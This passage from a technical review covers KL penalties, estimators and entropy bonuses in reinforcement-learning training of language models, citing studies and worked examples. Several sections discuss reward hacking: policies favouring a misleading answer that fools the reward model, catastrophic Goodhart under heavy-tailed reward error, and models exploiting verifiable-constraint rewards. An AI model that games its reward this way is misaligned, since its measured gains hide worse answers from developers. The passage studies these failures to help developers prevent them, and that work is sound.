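The coefficient set in a configuration file may differ from b in this formula. Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the division changes the exponent from 1/b to 1/(b√(p(1 − p))), where p is the current policy's success rate. This has the same effect as halving b at a success rate of 50%, or dividing it by ten at 1%.

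Mroueh analyses training as a series of rounds, each using the success rate from the previous round and keeping the original reference model. With a KL coefficient b of 1 and a reference model that is right 30% of the time, the success rate rises to 79% after one round and above 99.9% after nine. Without division by the standard deviation, it stops at 54%. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The same coefficient can therefore set a much stronger penalty in one system than in another.

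These calculations assume that training reaches the optimum, which it often doesn't. Mroueh trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems with b = 0.1, and its success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At that coefficient, the optimal model would almost always correctly answer any question the original model gets right at least 1% of the time. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from something other than the penalty, such as limited training or questions the original model never gets right, on which Mroueh saw little change.

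Sampling is also a problem for hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 0.16% chance of including a correct one. When all the answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and provide no learning signal for GRPO, whatever the value of b.

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons to keep a penalty. Training on reward alone can damage abilities the model learned earlier, an effect known as the alignment tax. The penalty also makes it easier to learn from limited data. To get within ε of the best possible score, their algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(bε), while the usual guarantees without a penalty require about 1/ε². But this score includes the penalty, so the result doesn't show that the model reaches the highest possible reward with fewer samples.

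### When the reward is faulty

Reward models trained on human preferences make mistakes. Suppose the reference is right 30% of the time, as before, but once in 10,000 times it writes a wrong answer that fools the reward model. Correct answers earn 1, ordinary wrong answers earn 0, and the misleading answer earns 2. The formula now gives these optima:

| b | Average reward | Correct answers | Misleading answer |
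|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 54% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 94% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

As b falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the average reward nearly doubles, but accuracy drops from 94% to 12%. This is reward over-optimisation, where further increases in the measured reward make the answers worse. A developer who chose b by reward alone would pick the setting with the lowest accuracy in the table.

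Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect in language models. They trained policies against a proxy reward model and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model, which took the place of human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve that this earlier work fitted:

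R = d(A − B log d)

Here R is the true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. A and B are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The true reward rises, peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1), and returns to its starting level at d = e^(A/B). For any A and B, the whole gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

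Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original model, whatever the penalty's coefficient. With a penalty, training settled at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against distance, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked just as well. At the same gold score, the penalised runs also had higher proxy scores, which made the proxy more misleading. They therefore set the penalty to zero in the rest of their reinforcement-learning experiments.

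### Rare answers with extreme rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a worse case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the reward model's error. How much a KL penalty can help depends on how often X is extremely large.

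A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−kt) as t grows. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite at every b, so the penalised problem has no optimum.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the reference policy's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that copies the reference but raises this probability to 10/t increases the average reward by at least about 10 for any large t. Its KL divergence is about 1.06 at t = 100, 0.15 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. As t grows, the extreme answers become so rare that they add little to the KL divergence, but their rewards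 are large enough to keep the average high.

If the true utility is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the average utility near its original level. The policy can therefore earn unlimited reward without becoming more useful than the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and for any reweighted distribution of texts, there is a policy that produces it.

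Light tails rule out this kind of failure. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 for any policy. Suppose utility V and error X are independent and both follow this distribution. The penalised optimum then raises the average of each by 1/b. At b = 0.1, utility rises by 10 and measured reward by 20. The measured improvement is twice the real one, but lowering b still makes the answers better. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility grows without limit as b falls to zero if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit.

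They also find the same weakness in a method with no KL penalty, which accepts only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the accepted answers returns to its original level if the error in the reward is sufficiently heavy-tailed. If the error is independent of utility and has light enough tails, the average utility grows without limit.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

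Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model and for Starling on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with light tails.

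Random samples rarely include extreme values, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. Favouring ordinary answers with high rewards would raise it far more at the same divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so larger rewards could exist elsewhere.

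The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case utility might grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because a policy could then gain more reward by giving up quality to make its rare extreme answers more extreme.

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee safety either, because the error may depend on utility. Suppose utility follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for answers whose utility is below −1 or above 1, but between those values it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of utility and has light tails. Yet nearly all the answers with very high rewards come from the middle group, so selecting for reward can't raise average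 utility much above 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa's group tested seem light-tailed.

### Alternatives to a KL penalty

The simplest protection against extreme rewards is to cap them. In the example with the misleading answer, a cap of 1 would make that answer worth no more than a correct one, so its share would stay below 0.04% at every b. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can introduce a new error when extreme outcomes matter. An agent that trades stocks would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one if the cap gave both the same reward.

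Kwa and colleagues describe another proposal, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), which penalises changes in how often the policy visits each situation (its state occupancy) rather than changes in its individual actions. A policy can differ only slightly from the reference in each action and still end up in very different situations, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly further at each moment and leaves the road. But if the penalty on state occupancy is still a KL divergence, heavy-tailed rewards can make it fail in the same way.

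The chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to rare answers:

χ²(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a)²/ρ(a) − 1

With the chi-squared divergence, the average reward can rise by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reference model's rewards. As long as that standard deviation is finite, a small divergence therefore allows only a small change in average reward, even with heavy tails. In the 1/t³ example, raising the average by 10 would need a chi-squared divergence of at least 133, whereas the KL divergence could be close to zero.

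This protection also means a larger penalty for rare successes. If the reference is right once in 10,000 times, a policy that is always right has a chi-squared divergence of at least 9,999, compared with at least 9.2 for KL divergence. Neither divergence depends on whether an answer is correct, so a penalty that discourages rare misleading answers also discourages rare correct ones.

### Training without the penalty

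For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. These verifiable rewards leave no learned reward model to exploit, which weakens the case for a KL penalty. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because it requires a second copy of the model to calculate the reference probabilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, cites several groups that had argued for removing the penalty because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn long chains of reasoning. *DeepTool* (2026) trains a model to combine reasoning with the use of software tools, and sets the penalty's coefficient to zero.

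A program can also accept bad answers if it checks the wrong thing. For example, one that only counts paragraphs would accept three paragraphs of nonsense as a three-paragraph essay. Mroueh cites a 2024 study by Lambert and colleagues in which models exploited rewards for verifiable constraints when the KL penalty was weak. A verifiable reward is therefore a good reason to drop the penalty only if the answers that pass the check are good.

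Some KL penalties are meant to stop several updates on one batch of answers from moving the policy too far from that data. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without such a penalty when rewards came only at the end of a task, and error rose during training. These models were trained from scratch, so there was no original model to preserve. The penalty instead tied the policy to the version that had generated the latest batch, a reference that changes as training continues. The collapse is evidence for limiting the size of updates, but it doesn't show that a model should stay close to its original version.

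### Resetting the reference

In *Scaling Up RL*, the NVIDIA team kept the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001. They respond that the argument for removing it often applies to base models, which haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so they had more reason to keep the trained model close to it.

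One team trained a language model with a modified version of GRPO on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training used about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs. As training went on, the KL penalty came to dominate the loss and the policy updates became smaller. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. For example, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply as the first run continued, but improved again after a reset.

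At b = 0.0001, even a KL divergence of 100 reduces the reward by only 0.01, so it isn't obvious why the coefficient would matter. One possible reason is that GRPO centres the rewards in each group on zero, so the reward part of the loss can be close to zero even when its gradient is large. The KL term could then make up most of the loss without having much influence on training, but this wouldn't explain the smaller updates. Another possibility is that the code's estimate of the KL term was sometimes much larger than the true divergence.

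The formula for the optimum shows what resetting does in theory. If each round reaches its optimum before the next reset, every round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r(a)/b) and rescales. After n rounds the result is

ρ(a) e^(n·r(a)/b) / Z

which is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of b/n. For a correct reward with b = 1 and a reference that is right 30% of the time, the success rates after one, two, three and four rounds are 54%, 76%, 90% and 96%. Resetting gradually removes the distortion, as it did in the two-player games.

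If the reward is faulty, resetting also gradually removes the protection. In the example with the misleading answer, five rounds at b = 1 bring accuracy to 94%, but ten bring it down to 12%. Developers who use resets have to watch for over-optimisation, because the coefficient no longer limits how far the model moves.

A related problem appeared in NVIDIA's third run, when answers suddenly became much longer because the model repeated itself and didn't stop. The team added a penalty for answers that didn't end properly. The earlier reset may not have caused the problem, since the team had also added new training data. Either way, the problem shows that checking answers didn't cover everything the team wanted.

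*Scaling Up RL* reports average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 54.8% on logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 18.1% in instruction following. Its results section gives slightly higher figures for some, including 15.7% for mathematics. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from correct formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

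These results show that a model can keep improving through long training with a small penalty and resets, but not how much either contributed. The comparison of training with and without the penalty focused on entropy, which fell sharply without it, rather than on final benchmark scores. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and some coincided with other changes, such as sampling more answers per question. A run with the same changes but no KL term would better test the penalty's contribution.

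### How strong is the penalty in practice?

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work better. The report doesn't give the coefficients or explain the difference, but the type of reward may explain it. The developers used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model for general tasks, where over-optimisation is a greater risk. They also trained on reasoning, agent and human-alignment tasks in a single stage, which they say avoided the loss of earlier abilities common in multi-stage training. Mixing tasks can therefore help preserve earlier abilities, as a KL penalty does.

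Not all researchers follow this pattern. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in domains with verifiable answers and no KL term in its main experiments on other domains. The table lists the settings from the papers discussed here.

| Source | Task | Reference | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mroueh | School mathematics | Original model | 0.1 |
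| *Target Policy Optimization* | Controlled tasks, trained from scratch | Policy that generated the batch | 0.04 |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | School mathematics | Not specified | 0.001 |
| *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* | Verifiable answers | Not specified | 0.001 |
| *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* | Other answers | None | 0 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Five domains | Reset periodically | 0.0001 |
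| *DeepTool* | Reasoning with tools | None | 0 |

If the reward is accurate, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a KL coefficient of 0.001 hardly changes the best achievable success rate. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by e^1000, which would outweigh almost any initial odds against one. If such a small penalty affects accuracy, it must do so by changing the course of training rather than by moving the optimum.

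Even a tiny penalty affects which correct answers the model prefers. Without one, a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the same reward as one that varies among correct answers, so both are optimal. Adding the penalty leaves only one optimum, which keeps the reference policy's proportions among the correct answers. Similarly, adding a small penalty to the flat loss (x + y − 2)² selected one point from a line of equally good solutions. Training may not preserve those proportions in practice.

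## Does the penalty in the code match the penalty on paper?

The optimum for a KL-penalised policy assumes that training follows the exact reverse KL. Code can't compute this divergence for whole texts, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) puts the vocabulary of a modern language model at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from a few sampled answers. Even if the estimate is accurate, the resulting penalty in training can be absent, reversed, or otherwise different from the intended one.

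### Two estimators

For an answer a sampled from the policy π, with reference policy ρ, the two most common estimators are

K1 = log(π(a)/ρ(a))

K3 = ρ(a)/π(a) − 1 − log(ρ(a)/π(a))

K1 and K3 are both unbiased, meaning that they average to KL(π‖ρ) over many samples from π. For K1, this follows directly from the definition of reverse KL. K3 adds ρ/π − 1, which averages to zero because Σ π(a)·ρ(a)/π(a) = Σ ρ(a) = 1. For a whole text, code usually computes the estimate for each token, given the tokens before it, and sums them.

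K3 can be much less noisy than K1. Suppose the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives each 0.5. The reverse KL is 0.020. K1 is 0.182 for the first answer and −0.223 for the second, while K3 is 0.016 and 0.027. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says K3 helps stabilise training because it has this lower variance and is never negative. But the advantage shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference. If the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, both estimators have a standard deviation of about 0.67.

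### Why an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient

Code can subtract the estimate from the reward, where the training algorithm treats it as a fixed number like any other reward, or add it to the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. Early training on human feedback subtracted K1 from the reward, and GRPO popularised adding K3 to the loss.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show why the placement matters. Let k(a) be either estimator. The divergence is Σ π(a)k(a), and both factors depend on the policy's parameters, so the product rule gives

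∇KL = average of ∇k(a) + average of k(a)∇log π(a)

The gradient of the expected penalty has two parts. One comes from the change in the estimate for a given answer, and the other from the change in how often the policy gives each answer. When the estimate is in the loss, the software computes only the first part, because it can't differentiate through sampling that has already happened. Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the second part.

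For K1, ∇k is ∇log π, which averages to Σ ∇π(a). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient without keeping the policy close to the reference. Putting K1 in the reward gives the full gradient of the reverse KL.

For K3, ∇k is (1 − ρ/π)∇log π, which averages to −Σ ρ(a)∇log π(a). This is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(ρ‖π), so using K3 in the loss penalises the wrong divergence. The gradients from using K3 in the loss and in the reward must add up to the reverse-KL gradient, so K3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

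Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, argue that the restraint K3 provides in the loss is accidental. It comes entirely from the term ρ/π − 1, which is meant to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the restraint by λ. At λ = 0 the estimator is K1, and the restraint disappears.

### A case with two outcomes

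Suppose the policy chooses between two outcomes and gives the first a probability of 0.01, while the reference gives it 0.9. The policy has one parameter, the logit z, which is the logarithm of the odds of the first outcome. Training moves z against the gradient of the penalty, so a negative gradient raises z and brings the policy closer to the reference.

| Configuration | Gradient if the first outcome is drawn (1%) | Gradient if the second is drawn (99%) | Average |
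|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −4.45 | −0.023 | −0.07 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | −88.1 | −0.009 | −0.89 |
| K3 in the reward | 83.7 | −0.014 | 0.82 |

The true reverse-KL gradient is −0.07, and only using the K1 estimator in the reward matches it. Using the K3 estimator in the loss pulls the policy towards the reference 13 times as hard as the true gradient does, and most of that pull comes from one large step per 100 samples.

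Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The reference nearly always produces the first outcome, but when the policy samples it, K3 is 84.5, and subtracting that from the reward makes the policy produce it even less often. K1 is −4.5 for the same outcome, so subtracting it increases the reward.

### The optimum under forward KL

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the reference. With a reward added, however, they lead to different policies. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward-KL penalty:

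π(a) = b·ρ(a) / (λ − r(a))

Now λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares this solution with the reverse-KL optimum in three of the earlier examples, where a correct answer earns 1 and the misleading answer earns 2. Each answer counts as a single outcome.

| Reference policy | Coefficient b | Outcome measured | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 30% of the time | 0.1 | Correct answers | over 99.9% | 93% |
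| Right once in 10,000 times | 0.1 | Correct answers | 69% | 90% |
| Right 30% of the time, misleading once in 10,000 | 1 | Misleading answers | 0.05% | 35% |

Forward KL keeps more of the reference's common wrong answers, but does less to discourage rare answers. Moving a third of the probability to one rare answer adds about 0.4 to the forward KL, whether the reference gives that answer once in 10,000 times or once in a billion. The reverse KL rises as the answer gets rarer in the reference. A developer who relies on the penalty to limit the effects of a faulty reward model may therefore get much less protection from K3 in the loss than the formula on paper would give.

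Tang and Munos confirmed the difference on a problem with 100 possible answers and random rewards. With the correct gradient, the policy came closer to the reverse-KL optimum as they used more samples per step. With K3 in the loss, the policy stopped getting closer to that optimum and approached the forward-KL optimum instead.

### From single tokens to whole texts

The policy's choice of one token also affects how far it diverges from the reference model later in the text. Suppose both models start a text with word A or word B, each half the time. They agree on the rest of the text after A, but the KL divergence over the rest is 2 after B. The total divergence is therefore 1, and the policy could lower it by choosing B less often. A penalty that differentiates each token's KL separately leaves out this incentive, because the models already agree on the probabilities of A and B.

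Tang and Munos show that such token-level losses give at best part of the gradient for the whole text. K3 in the loss doesn't give even that part. It follows the forward KL for each token, but over passages that the policy wrote. The forward KL between whole texts would use passages from the reference instead. K1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's update includes the penalties for all later tokens.

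### Experiments with language models

Shah and colleagues tested the four configurations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. They used coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and sampled five answers per question from the current policy. The asynchronous runs in the table, described below, used answers from older versions of the policy.

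| Configuration | Average penalty gradient with fresh answers | Training on fresh answers | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse | Unstable |

K3 in the reward caused collapse in both models at every coefficient. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 1 and stable at 0.05, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of its run at 0.1. When its training was stable, Qwen performed about as well as it did with no penalty, as we would expect from a term whose average gradient is zero.

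The researchers then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics questions and on college physics, chemistry and biology, which weren't part of the training. They averaged accuracy over 32 answers per question and three random seeds. K1 in the reward did better for both models. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative gain over K3 in the loss was 6% in mathematics and 19% in the sciences for Qwen, but 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences for Llama. The gain therefore wasn't consistently larger on untrained subjects than on trained ones.

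Another test gives better evidence that the gradient matters rather than the estimator. Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the product rule, so even K3 has the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at a coefficient of 0.1. Using K3 in both places worked better than using it in the loss alone. It also gave the best results of any configuration in the sciences, though K1 in the reward was best in mathematics.

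However, using the same coefficient doesn't make two penalties equally strong. K3 in the loss can be much stronger, as in the two-outcome case, and Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the coefficient rose. K3 may have done worse partly because its penalty was too strong, rather than because it followed the wrong divergence. Tuning the coefficient separately for each configuration would help settle this. The researchers also measured entropy and forward KL during training, but concluded that neither explained the difference in accuracy.

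The penalty didn't always help, either. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, using fresh answers. Training without the penalty worked better than the runs that included it with a coefficient of 0.1.

### Asynchronous training

Large training systems often save time by generating answers with an older copy of the policy while they update the current one. The answers then no longer come from the policy being trained, so none of the four configurations gives the exact gradient for whole texts.

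Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows older answers. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. With a coefficient of 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty, while the other two configurations were unstable. In the final tests of the MATH model, K1 in the reward again did better than K3 in the loss on every task.

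Training can therefore be stable even when the gradient is biased, so a stable training curve doesn't show that the code applies the intended penalty. K3 in the loss has a biased gradient, but it still pulls the policy towards the reference, which may be enough to keep training stable. K1 in the loss adds noise without this pull, and K3 in the reward can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### When the difference is small

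If the policy stays close to the reference, the choice of divergence hardly matters. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, reverse KL is 0.0201 and forward KL is 0.0204. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with a coefficient of 0.001 and plotted its training reward against its reverse KL. The curves were similar whether they put K3 in the loss or used the correct token-level gradient.

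This comparison is fairer in one respect, because it measures how much reward each method gains for a given divergence. But it covers only reward during training, so it doesn't contradict the differences Shah and colleagues found in later tests. Their coefficients for fresh answers were also 50 to 1,000 times larger. Many recent systems use a coefficient of 0.001 or less. In short runs at that strength, replacing K3 in the loss may make little difference. Tang and Munos expect the choice to matter more in long runs, where the policy can move much further.

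One experiment tested a large divergence by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the sole goal of reducing the reverse KL between them. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, while K3 in the loss made little progress. A gradient that also accounted for later tokens worked better still. The test favours the correct gradient, since putting K3 in the loss optimises a different divergence from the one measured, but a developer who chose K3 to minimise reverse KL would be making the same mistake.

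### Correcting K3

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a missing factor in GRPO's penalty. When an older policy, π_old, generates the answers, the code should multiply K3 by the importance weight π/π_old, which corrects for the difference in how likely the two policies are to choose each token.

This also corrects the gradient when the answers are fresh. The weight then equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, so differentiating the product gives both terms of the product rule. In the two-outcome case, the sample that contributed −88.1 through the loss gains the missing 83.7, leaving about −4.5. The large ratio ρ/π cancels, which gives the same result as K1 in the reward.

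*DeepSeek-V3.2* adopted the same correction. Its developers describe the original K3 as a source of instability, because a token that is unlikely under the policy but likely under the reference can receive an unlimited weight. They write that the resulting noisy updates accumulate and lower the quality of later samples. Shah and colleagues' runs with K3 in the loss, by contrast, stayed stable. The length of training may explain the difference, since DeepSeek trained for thousands of steps and Shah and colleagues for a few hundred. DeepSeek introduced several other stabilising changes with the correction, so we can't tell from the finished model how much the correction helped. The correction also fixes the gradient only for each token's KL, not for the whole text. Shah and colleagues note that a full correction would need to weight entire sequences, which makes the gradient very noisy for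 long texts.

Zhang and colleagues tested their framework on Qwen3-4B, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition. After 400 training steps, their best method on the 2025 problems scored 53%, compared with 34% for GRPO and 45% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These gains can't be credited to the corrected penalty alone either, because the new methods also updated the reference during training and differed from GRPO in how they limited large updates. DAPO's developers also argue against using a KL penalty at all. The results didn't favour one direction of KL. Among the versions that differentiate the loss directly, forward KL did better on the 2024 problems (59% against 45%) and reverse KL did better on the 2025 problems (53% against 47%).

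### Other estimators

A third estimator, K2 = ½(log(π/ρ))², has the opposite problem from K3. Its average isn't the reverse KL, but its gradient, log(π/ρ)∇log π, has the correct average when the answers are sampled from the current model. For a single outcome, K2 in the loss is therefore equivalent to K1 in the reward. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have chosen estimators for how well they measure the divergence and overlooked how they behave as a loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports K3's value but trains with K2's gradient.

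K2 is also safer when the code computes a single divergence estimate for a whole text. If the reference gives a text a log-probability 20 higher than the policy does, K2 is 200, while K3 is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) chose K2 for this reason, after comparing all three estimators on Sudoku puzzles.

Calculating part of the divergence exactly also reduces noise. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so code can compare the two models' complete distributions at each position in a sampled text. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimator from these exact local divergences. *EMA Policy Gradient* limits the exact calculation to the most likely tokens and samples the rest. Its first version had the right average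 value but a biased gradient, like K3 in the loss, so the method includes a correction term.

Verma recommends putting the KL term in the reward until software libraries include the importance-weighted K3. Shah and colleagues list settings that put K1 in the reward in the common libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. Verma also advises developers to record the estimator, where it is placed and how the code averages the loss over tokens, because the same training recipe can give different results in different libraries.

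## Do entropy and KL terms keep a policy diverse?

A policy can collapse onto a few outputs because early choices keep reinforcing themselves. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this problem in reasoning models, where researchers call it entropy collapse. Entropy falls very low during training, so the model stops exploring new lines of reasoning and may settle on a worse policy than it could have learned.

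Falling entropy isn't always a problem, because a model that learns to avoid mistakes also becomes less random. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split a policy's entropy on a question into three parts:

H = h(p) + p·H₊ + (1 − p)·H₋

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, H₊ is the entropy among correct answers, H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(p), the entropy of whether an answer is correct, is at most 0.693. In the experiments, H₋ was usually several times H₊. If H₊ is 10 and H₋ is 40, raising accuracy from 30% to 90% lowers the total entropy from 31.6 to 13.3, even if the correct answers stay as varied as before.

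Researchers often measure diversity with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, its pass@k is no higher than its pass@1.

### What an entropy bonus can cost

An entropy bonus adds τH(π) to the expected reward, where τ is the coefficient. If there are n possible outputs and u is the uniform distribution over them, then

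KL(π‖u) = log n − H(π)

Since log n is constant, the bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution.

The reward it can cost has a simple upper limit. Let R₀ be the highest possible expected reward, reached by a policy π₀, and let R be the expected reward of the policy π that is best with the bonus. Because π has the highest total, R + τH(π) is at least R₀ + τH(π₀). Entropy lies between 0 and log n, so

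R₀ − R ≤ τ log n

With two possible answers and τ = 0.01, the bonus can reduce the reward by at most 0.007. For texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000, log n is about 11,800, so even τ = 0.001 gives a limit of 11.8, which is too large to be useful if rewards range from 0 to 1. If the code averages entropy over the tokens instead of summing it, the limit at the same τ is only 0.012.

A bonus on the entropy of whole outputs can also make a policy choose a worse option more often because there are more ways to carry it out. Suppose one answer earns 1 and 100 others earn 0.9 each. With a bonus weight of τ = 0.01, the optimal policy gives the best answer more than 99% of the time. At τ = 0.05, it gives one of the worse answers 93% of the time.

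### Entropy coefficients for reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models have found τ hard to set. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes runs with τ set to 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. In all four, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. Entropy rose faster when τ was larger. In another comparison, two runs with τ set to 0.001 differed only in their dataset, but entropy fell steadily in one and rose in the other.

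*Magistral* (2025), a technical report from Mistral, describes a similar problem with a 3-billion-parameter model. With the same entropy coefficient, entropy fell on mathematics problems but rose too far on a mixture of mathematics and code. Mistral instead raised the upper clipping limit, which restricts how much an update can increase a token's probability. This kept entropy up on the mathematics data and let it fall on the mixture.

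Verma concludes from his own runs that no constant bonus is stable. A coefficient that balances the pressure towards collapse at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. If it is too strong, the model spreads its probability too widely and writes incoherent text. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this entropy explosion and adds that the randomness makes it harder to learn which choices led to a reward.

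An excessive entropy bonus does more harm when answers are long. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, about 90% of 100-token answers contain none, but only about 0.005% of 10,000-token answers do. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that a bonus that works well on short texts can therefore lead a model away from useful reasoning on long ones. In its experiments, a coefficient of 0.05 destabilised training, and the policy could degrade into a uniform distribution.

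Some newer methods encourage entropy only where it is likely to help. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduces SIREN, which limits the entropy bonus to plausible tokens and to points where the model is uncertain. Both entropy and pass@k stayed higher than with the baseline. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy-based term to each token's learning signal without directly maximising entropy, and reports better reasoning than with an ordinary entropy bonus.

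But higher entropy may not improve the final model. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with plain GRPO, with an entropy bonus added to the loss, and with an entropy bonus added to the reward. Both bonuses had a coefficient of 0.01. After 500 steps, all three runs continued with plain GRPO for another 500. Both bonuses raised entropy while they were active, but neither led to higher final accuracy. This is evidence against a temporary bonus early in training, though a bonus that stays in place or targets particular tokens might still help.

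### Two acceptable answers

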